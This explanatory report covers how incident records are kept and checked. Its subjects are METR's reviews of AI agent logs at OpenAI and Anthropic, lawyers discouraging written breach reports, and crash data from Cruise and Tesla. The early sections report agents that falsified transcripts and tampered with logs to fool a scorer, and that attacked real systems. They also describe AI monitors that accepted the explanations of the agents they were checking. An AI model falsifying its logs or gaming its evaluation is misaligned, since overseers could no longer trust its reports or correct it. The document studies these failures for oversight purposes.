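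If Anthropic had given an auditor its original 141,000 transcripts in July, the auditor could have read every one without finding the January incident, because Anthropic had mistakenly left that run off its list of runs to search. A buyer who sees a claim such as "three incidents in 141,006 runs" needs to know how the company chose the runs, and only the company could have explained that.

The missing incident came to light partly because Anthropic had to assemble its records for METR's planned investigation, though METR did not find the incident itself. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring if both stages worked, but Anthropic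 chose the signs to look for, and its own model reviewed the flagged transcripts.

An auditor can't replace such a search with a random sample. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,000 runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Sampling works well for estimating how much of a known event the records cover, as at OpenAI, but poorly for finding rare events that nobody has reported.

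### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

OpenAI's investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. In at least 96 transcripts, the log showed a command or result that did not match what had happened. The cases they found were small, easily recognised tests, such as an agent replacing a harmless line of output to see whether it could. They found no agent falsifying transcripts to hide a large amount of activity, but they acknowledge that more sophisticated falsification would be harder to detect.

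The entries were false from the start, so this is a failure of faithfulness rather than integrity. A buyer who checked the entries' hashes would have confirmed only that the false entries had not been changed.

Agents also tried to edit or delete earlier records. They often altered log files inside their own test environments, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a different mechanism recorded them. This supports keeping logs where the agent cannot write. But the falsified commands and results appeared even in these better-protected transcripts. To catch them, an investigator would need a record from another system that the command should have affected, such as the database in the retailer's case.

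In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out the answer another way and believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, though OpenAI's version of the test did no such check. At least 20% of the agents in the collection showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Companies that plan to grade or monitor agents by reading their logs should take this seriously, because an agent that expects its log to affect its score has a reason to falsify it.

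The agents did not seem to disguise their written reasoning, and some openly described their tampering in it, which presumably made the tampering easier to find. But written reasoning can mislead in other ways. In July, Anthropic explained that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

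The company reached this view by running experiments on the transcripts. In the incident that concerned it most, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in that run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explained less of its behaviour than the transcript suggested.

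Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can compare the model's reasoning with the actions recorded with it. Repeating the experiment would also require access to the model. The investigators at OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but could not run the main model, so they could not test its stated motives by experiment.

### Using AI to read the logs

Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues read selected passages and tried to check the agents' work, but they acknowledge that they often had to rely on it.

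Some of that work was poor. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

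Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own monitoring when it tested whether a new system that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have caught its incidents. The system caught all of them except the Mythos 5 case, where it concluded from the model's reasoning that the target was simulated and nobody was being harmed. In both companies' cases, an AI system too readily accepted the explanation of the agent it was supposed to check.

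OpenAI's case raises a more specific concern about independence. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to report on the attacking agents, and about 5% of those agents ran on the same model, so it was reporting on some copies of itself. The investigators saw no sign that it lied, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its attacker log, but it could choose models that OpenAI did not control. Investigators in a developer's offices could similarly run another company's downloadable model on the developer's machines, so the transcripts would not leave. That model might be just as easy to fool, but there would be less reason to expect it to favour the agents under investigation, and people could check the passages where two models disagreed.

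### Access on the company's terms

METR's work at OpenAI was one of several reviews that depended on a company's consent. In the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," meaning agents running on their own without people's knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). The finding came out before the public knew of any of the summer's break-ins, so outside access did produce a useful early warning. But a finding about AI companies in general does not help a buyer choose between different companies' agents.

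METR later reviewed individual Anthropic documents and claims, on terms that varied considerably.

| METR's work in 2026 | Evidence METR used | Company's control over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, August | Transcripts, message board, staff interviews | Could redact non-public information |
| Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact the review or veto it, but did neither |
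| How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Confidential company information | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

The October review assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public report would probably have formed too favourable a view.

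That is a strong argument for giving outsiders access, but also a reason to be cautious about relying on this kind of review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, without the logs behind it. If Anthropic had left the same examples out of its internal report, the reviewers would have had no way to notice.

METR had broader access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers could see less of what METR saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. So readers know roughly how much is missing, but for the main findings they have to trust METR's judgement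 instead of Anthropic's.

Critics can reasonably object that these investigations are not independent. The company decides whether to invite METR, what to show it and, to some extent, what it may publish. An investigator who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften criticism.

METR largely concedes the last point. In a footnote to the OpenAI report, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and does not want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. They knew their report might make companies less willing to invite investigators in future, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They also made edits in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, but they stand by their substantive claims.

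In the reporting sum, METR is trying to keep *R*, what a company loses by disclosing, low enough that companies keep inviting it. The events of August give this approach some support. After the second visit, the investigators planned to publish a warning that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI invited them back and supplied most of what was missing, although it had no obligation to. It might never have given a more hostile investigator access.

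METR (2026) also had some influence on Anthropic in the spring. It published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version as the updated review anticipated.

But relying on goodwill works only when the company wants an investigation. OpenAI invited METR after the Hugging Face attack was public, when refusing would have looked bad. Outsiders had no such leverage over OpenAI in the German wiki and Medicare portal cases, because almost none of them knew that its agents were responsible. METR's reply is a good defence of accepting limited access when the alternative is none. It also supports giving some investigators a legal right to see the logs, since they would not need to worry about being invited back.

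### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no more specific reason.

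The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said he replied that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warn in the letter that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

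Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence that would settle the matter is again in OpenAI's own records. A company can have legitimate reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, even if the recipient is a safety organisation. Either way, other employees may say less to METR if they can't tell which conversations are safe. The investigators in August had relied on staff to explain how OpenAI had assembled its datasets, and had learned about the earlier message boards from staff.

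A company can reduce that uncertainty by saying in advance what employees may share. Anthropic's agreement with METR over its four incidents permits employees to disclose confidential information and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

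## How fear of lawsuits keeps findings unwritten after data breaches

Companies that fear lawsuits may write less down, just as employees who fear for their jobs may tell investigators less. The best evidence that companies do this comes from data breaches. US companies usually call a lawyer first after a breach, and the lawyer then hires and directs the technical investigators, partly to keep their findings out of court.

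### What an opponent in court can demand

In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents before trial. This process, called discovery, covers emails, internal reports and logs, even embarrassing ones. Companies that want to withhold a document mostly rely on two exceptions. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with an outside expert whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit.

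Neither exception hides the underlying facts. If an investigator tells a company's lawyer that a server had no password, the letter may be privileged, but the people suing can still ask whether the server had a password. They can often get the event logs and network diagrams the investigator worked from, but they lose the expert's explanation of what those records mean.

A company can also lose the protection by sharing a document. Showing it to any third party can end attorney-client privilege, while work-product protection usually survives unless the document reaches an opponent. Courts disagree about whether a company that gives a protected report to a regulator can still withhold it from people who sue. So a cautious company has a reason to withhold the report even from a regulator that only wants to learn from it.

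### The Capital One report

In July 2019 the bank Capital One found that an intruder had stolen the personal data of about 100 million customers. The next day it hired a law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant sent the law firm a report with a timeline of the breach, an analysis of which defences had failed, and recommended fixes. The law firm then passed the report on to the bank.

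Customers sued and asked for the report. Capital One refused, claiming work-product protection, but a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over in May 2020 and a district judge upheld the order in June. To withhold the report, Capital One had to show that the prospect of a lawsuit was the driving force behind it, and that the bank would not have obtained much the same report otherwise. It failed to show the second.

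Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach. Willkie (2020), a law firm's summary of the case, says the bank paid some of Mandiant's fees directly and did not relabel the costs as "Legal" until December 2019. About 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm received the report. According to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*, the court took this sharing as evidence that the bank had wanted the report mainly for business and regulatory reasons, but did not treat it as giving up the protection.

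Capital One objected that the magistrate judge had relied too heavily on the earlier contract and on how the bank later used the report. The district court found no fault with the judge's conclusions, according to the law firm Proskauer. The ruling is reasonable, since any bank would want to know how an intruder got in, whether or not anyone sued. But it meant that the more widely a company used a report to improve its security, the harder the report would be to keep from plaintiffs.

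### What lawyers told investigators afterwards

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied how lawyers responded. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews with breach lawyers, insurers, regulators, forensic investigators (who work out how an intruder got in) and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that 75% of investigations produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases.

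Lawyers also changed other practices that had hurt Capital One, and investigators described the costs.

| Fact in the Capital One case | What some lawyers now do | Cost to the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The bank already had a contract with Mandiant | Hire investigators who are new to the client | They must learn the network in the middle of an emergency |
| About 50 employees received the report | Limit findings to a few decision-makers | Technical staff miss much of the discussion |
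| The bank paid Mandiant directly | Pay from the legal budget, or have the law firm do the hiring | Investigators may put the lawyer's wishes before the client's |
| A full written report existed | Ask for a phone call, a few slides or a lawyer's memo | The company has less to check its progress against later |

Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One gave the example of an investigator who proposes nine fixes to a client that makes only three. If one of the other six would have stopped a later breach, the list becomes evidence of negligence. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough. Investigators disagreed, because staff leave and details get lost, and one pointed out that a client can't block 7,000 internet addresses from a phone call. IT managers also lose a document they could have used to argue for a bigger security budget.

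One lawyer explained that plaintiffs fight hard to get a report, so it is easier to tell them that there isn't one. A company that never asked for a report can say so truthfully, and a judge can't order it to produce a document that nobody wrote. This gives the company an honest way to use the exception that Dye found in the theory of disclosure, where sellers with bad news hide among sellers who have no news.

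The existing reports are an unrepresentative sample. Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report if the client's security had been good, and less willing if it had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. Even a complete collection of breach reports would therefore make security look better than it was and omit many of the most instructive failures.

Insurers almost never see written findings, although they often pay for much of the investigation. An insurance broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them photograph the slides. One regulator said companies often had no report to give, but that calls with technical staff were usually enough to establish whether a company had broken the law. A state insurance regulator had more success getting information because it could threaten to revoke a company's licence.

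Payment-card companies avoid this problem by making breach investigations a condition of doing business. Their security rules, which bind merchants by contract, require an investigator certified by the industry to examine a breach and share the results with the industry's standards council. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target accepted that plaintiffs could have the results of this investigation, and the court protected only a second one, which Target's lawyers supervised. Large buyers of AI agents could ask for a similar contract term.

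### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews can show that a practice exists and how people justify it, but Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common it is or what caused it. The 75% and 5% figures are each one person's estimate, and lawyers may misremember the years before Capital One.

The sample covers the busiest part of the industry well. The researchers interviewed lawyers from 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and investigators from 65% of the comparable security firms. But lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were also the most likely to oppose written reports, so the sample may overstate how often other lawyers oppose them. The researchers did not interview companies' general counsel, who might have given different reasons.

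Many interviewees also had a financial interest in their answers. Investigators sell reports, and some lawyers complained that the investigators' recommendations were partly advertisements for further services. Lawyers who stress secrecy make themselves harder to replace. The study did not compare the later security of companies that did and didn't receive a written report, so the claim that missing reports lead to more breaches is plausible but rests on expert opinion.

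Fear of lawsuits does not seem to discourage all written security work. Companies can rarely protect pre-breach security tests and risk assessments from legal discovery, yet most interviewees thought this did little to stop companies carrying them out. It did make some companies record problems less clearly. Lawyers removed dramatic language and red warning labels, and one responded to a terrible assessment by asking the security team to leave it as a draft.

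### The conviction of Uber's security chief

A company can usually decline to write a report without breaking the law, but it may be illegal to conceal a crime from the government. Joseph Sullivan was chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber when hackers stole data on millions of its users in 2016. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber's data security after an earlier breach. Sullivan paid the two hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. His side presented the payment as a bug bounty, a reward that companies offer to people who report security flaws. The public learned of the breach only in November 2017, after Uber appointed a new chief executive.

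In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime from the authorities. He received three years' probation. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *USA v. Sullivan* (Judge McKeown, 2025).

In his *Petition* (2026) to the Supreme Court, Sullivan argued that the judge should have told the jury to look for a "nexus," or link, between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. The government agreed that the law requires this link but disputed that his case raised the issue, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026). On June 29, the court declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026), so the conviction stands.

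The person who decides whether to report has much more to lose from a criminal conviction than from a fine paid by the company's shareholders, so the threat of conviction greatly raises *E*, the harm from being found out, in the reporting sum. But the case against Sullivan depended on an investigation that was already under way and a felony committed by outsiders. If an AI agent breaks into a system by accident, there may be no felony to conceal, because the main US computer-crime statute generally requires intent. A manager who says nothing about an agent's near miss faces even less risk of prosecution.

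Sullivan's conviction also does little to encourage written records. A security chief who wants to avoid a similar one will probably call a lawyer early. That is sensible, but the lawyer may then advise against a written report.

### From breach reports to agent logs

A detailed agent log helps both engineers and plaintiffs. In the retailer's case, the vendor's engineers would read the agent's written reasoning to find out why it mistook the live customer table for a test copy. If nothing had blocked the deletion, the retailer's lawyers would use the same log to show that the vendor had given the agent more access than it needed.

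The law probably protects agent logs less than it protects breach reports. Software writes the logs automatically, in the ordinary course of business and before anyone expects a lawsuit, so neither exception seems likely to apply. A breached company can avoid a damaging report by not asking for one, but a vendor would have to record less or delete its logs sooner. The vendor's later review of a log is more like a breach investigation, so it could have lawyers run the review and deliver the conclusions orally.

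These are inferences from data breaches, and there is little direct evidence about agents. Ezell and colleagues did not measure how much liability discourages AI companies from documenting incidents. Customers' privacy is another reason for short retention periods, and OpenAI disputes the anonymous allegations about its legal advisers.

Fear of lawsuits did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from publishing documents in 2026 that could help a plaintiff. OpenAI described the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript. Either the companies thought lawsuits were unlikely, or they cared more about public trust. But outsiders know about these documents because the companies chose to publish them, and they wouldn't know about a review that a company deliberately left unwritten.

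### Keeping both liability and the record

Companies should still face lawsuits over their agents, because liability can make safeguards worth buying. Suppose a safeguard costs a vendor 5 units and cuts the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5%. A failure would cost the vendor 40 units and its customers 160 (all figures are illustrative). If the vendor bears only its own losses, the safeguard saves it 2 units on average, which is less than the safeguard costs. If the vendor must also compensate its customers, the average saving rises to 10 units, which more than covers the cost.

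Now suppose records are so poor that customers can prove their case only 30% of the time. The expected saving falls to 4.4 units, and the vendor again does better without the safeguard. Liability therefore encourages care only if a usable record survives, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid creating or keeping one.

One proposed solution is to protect safety reports from discovery in lawsuits, much as aviation protects people who report their own mistakes from some penalties. *Privilege and Protection in Cybersecurity* (2019), from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, made an early proposal of this kind. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, it called for a limited privilege for communications with security professionals before and after a breach. An opponent could still get the material by showing a substantial need for it and no other way to obtain it.

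Schwarcz and colleagues think this protects too much, because a privilege that covers work from before a breach could tempt companies to bring in consultants just to shield routine scans and computer-generated logs. They also think it would do little to encourage companies to share reports, since a company could still lose the protection by sharing one with an insurer or most regulators. They would instead protect only the response to a breach, including messages among the company's own staff, and let the company share the results without losing the protection.

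In return, they would require companies to disclose standard facts about serious breaches. A more ambitious version of their proposal would add a separate system for preserving server logs, disk images and other raw evidence, which plaintiffs would receive in discovery. Outside technology providers could run this system. If the same rules applied to AI agents, a vendor could keep its engineers' frank analysis private but would have to hand over the agent's log.

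That seems a fair exchange, but only if both parts become law together. A privilege alone would leave plaintiffs and the public with less than they have now. Even with both, a plaintiff would have to pay experts to interpret the log, and if events were missing from it, the experts would be misled too.

The other remedy is to punish companies that destroy evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act against a party that loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit. The judge can impose the harshest measures, such as telling the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to that party, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the records. Lawsuits over car crashes have involved similar disputes about missing data.

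This remedy can come too late, because the duty to keep records generally begins only when a company should expect a lawsuit. A vendor that routinely deletes every log after 30 days has probably broken no rule if nobody notices a failure until the second month. Anthropic found its April incident in July only because it still had the transcripts. A minimum retention period, set by law or in the buyer's contract, would help with failures that take months to notice. A buyer could check compliance by asking the vendor for the log of one of its agent's runs from several months earlier.

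## Crash reports that rest on the carmaker's own data

Since 2021, carmakers have had to report to the US government crashes that involve automated driving. Their cars record what the software detected and did, and often send much of this data to the manufacturer. Regulators therefore rely heavily on the companies' own data, as they would with AI agents, but a crash also leaves evidence that the company doesn't control.

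### What the reporting order requires

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, created this duty through its Standing General Order. The order applies to named companies, including carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators. It covers self-driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive.

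NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, requires a company to report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. This includes crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. The reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns of the crash.

| Most serious result of the crash | Self-driving system | Driver assistance |
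|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage | Monthly, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had only one day to report many serious crashes, and a tow-away was enough to require a report even for crashes involving driver assistance. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, says the amendment significantly eased some duties. One advantage of the longer deadline is that a company with five days to investigate has less excuse for leaving out an important fact.

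NHTSA treats a company as knowing about a crash once it receives information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the claim. The reporting deadline runs from that point. Outsiders can often use a police report to establish that a crash happened. But whether the company had to report it depends on whether the system was on, and the company's data are usually the best evidence of that.

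The public sees less of each crash report than NHTSA does, because companies can claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Electrek (2026) reported in February that Tesla was redacting every crash description for its robotaxis in Austin, which had been involved in at least 14 incidents. Buyers comparing two companies' cars cannot read the full descriptions that NHTSA receives.

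The order also leaves out near misses, because it defines a crash as a physical impact. If a robotaxi runs a red light and narrowly misses a cyclist, the company doesn't have to report it under the order, though NHTSA can ask about such events separately.

### What Cruise told regulators

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her too. According to Cruise, the car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

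Cruise staff met several regulators and city officials the next day. The company later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what staff had disclosed, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. According to Fortune (2024), the firm found that staff had intended to play the full crash video at each meeting, but connection problems sometimes prevented it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, even at meetings where the full video played. Staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself," according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning* (2024), although two people who knew the video said the dragging was easy to miss. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA.

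The omission came out because government agencies talked to each other. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. According to the programmer Dan Luu's abridgement of the Quinn Emanuel report, the DMV complained that Cruise had shown it only part of the accident and had not disclosed the forward movement. The DMV said it had learned of that movement from another agency.

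Cruise stayed silent about the dragging even though more than 100 of its employees knew about it before the meetings, according to Quinn Emanuel. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and concluded that Cruise had "a basic misunderstanding of what regulatory authorities need to know." Staff were also intent on showing that the human driver had caused the accident, and gave journalists an incomplete video.

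The report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel included many embarrassing details and is still the best account of how the meetings went. But it did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, and intent was the question that mattered most to Cruise's legal position. Ten months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

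| Agency | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permit, no fine |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |

The fines come to about $2.1 million. GM lost roughly $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, so the fines equaled about seven hours of losses. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. But the DMV also considered the cars unsafe and might have suspended the permit even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, which gave staff a reason to stay quiet.

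### Tesla's late reports

By August 2025, Tesla had filed 2,308 of the roughly 2,600 reports of driver-assistance crashes, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. NHTSA attributes this partly to the size of Tesla's fleet. A carmaker whose cars send back little data might also report fewer crashes because it hears about fewer of them.

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla had submitted many of them in a single batch and others over time. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla said the delays came from a problem with its data collection, which it had since fixed.

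This could well be true. Hiding crashes and then reporting them in a batch would be an odd strategy, since every report shows the date of the crash. But NHTSA could not confirm the explanation from the reports, so it had to ask Tesla. In its September *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA listed more than 120 reports and asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash. It also asked for a history of system outages and details of faulty communication modules in the cars. Some reports gave their source as "Internal Data Process Review," and NHTSA asked what Tesla's employees had done to find those crashes.

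Crashes that Tesla had never reported were harder to investigate. NHTSA had received allegations that some customers' claims described such crashes, and in the September letter it told Tesla to list them all. In October, NHTSA replaced that letter and instead asked how Tesla handled such claims, especially when Tesla's own data did not support them. Citing a newspaper article, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla had until November 21, 2025, to answer. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding.

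### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over an earlier crash shows how much effort it can take to check a carmaker's claim that it has no data. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

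Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and asked for the car's "snapshot," data that Tesla can turn into a video of what Autopilot detected and planned. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla had found camera footage and some diagnostic data but no snapshot. It had searched its servers by the ID numbers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip. Neither search produced a match, so Tesla concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

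The police had not obtained the snapshot either. About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that a Tesla lawyer had arranged. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a technician copied some data for him but told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data on the day of the meeting.

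In August 2024, more than five years after the crash, the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who specialised in taking data from damaged Teslas. Tesla had suggested switching on the Autopilot computer, but he objected because an automatic update could overwrite the evidence, and he worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the snapshot, marked for deletion, and a confirmation that Tesla's servers had received it moments after the crash.

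Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had hidden the data deliberately. An engineer on the Autopilot team had testified that someone at Tesla probably took "affirmative action to delete" a copy from the company's central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent, though she ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

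Tesla had some reason to want the snapshot found. Its lawyer told the jury that the video helped the company because it showed that an attentive driver could have reacted. The plaintiffs used the same video to show that Autopilot had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at 116 feet without warning McGee. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers those distances in a little under two seconds and about 1.3 seconds. The jury needed the recording to decide which side was right.

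In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. The award consisted of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla said a pre-trial agreement would limit its payment to $172 million, but the plaintiffs disputed this (Michigan Public, 2025).

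Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla on July 9, lists the appeal as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in another brief that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, has also asked the court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

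### A recorder that others can read

The police would have had an easier job if the evidence had been on the car's event data recorder. This device, which nearly all new cars have, saves a few seconds of data when the car senses a crash. Federal rules specify what it must store, including the car's speed and use of the brake and accelerator in the five seconds before impact, whether the driver wore a seat belt, and when the airbags deployed. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the five-second period to 20 seconds for future cars.

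The manufacturer must also ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available. An investigator with the owner's consent or a court order can therefore buy or borrow the tool and read the data without asking the carmaker. This provides much of the independence that the Tesla snapshot lacked. The file must also include a field showing whether the recorder finished saving it, which provides a modest check on completeness.

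| | Event data recorder | Snapshot in the car | Snapshot on Tesla's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the contents | Federal regulator, as a minimum | Tesla | Tesla |
| Who can read it | Anyone with the tool and legal access | Tesla, or a rare expert with the hardware | Tesla |
| What it shows | Speed, pedals, belts, airbags | What Autopilot detected and planned | The same |
| How it can be lost | Damage to the device | Deletion or overwriting | Deletion or a failed search |

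The recorder is limited because the rules don't require it to store camera images or whether driver assistance was on. In the Benavides case, it could have shown how fast the car was going, but not whether Autopilot had detected the pedestrians. It might have recorded nothing useful about Cruise's accident, because the rules require a recording only after a sharp change in speed or an airbag deployment, and hitting a person may cause neither.

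Data on the company's servers are richer and survive a fire in the car, but the company controls them. The best protection in the Benavides case was that different parties held two copies. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, advises lawyers to make sure nobody touches the car's computer after a serious Tesla crash and to document who has handled its memory card. Securing the car's storage may be getting less useful, since greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

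### Whether late or missing reports cost enough

The order allows fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series. A single report 180 days late could cost $5 million. If all of the more than 120 Tesla reports that NHTSA listed were that late and broke the rules, the daily fines would exceed $600 million, but the maximum could limit the total to about $139 million. Tesla was worth roughly $1 trillion when the inquiry opened, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said it would be "worth basically zero" without its most advanced driving system.

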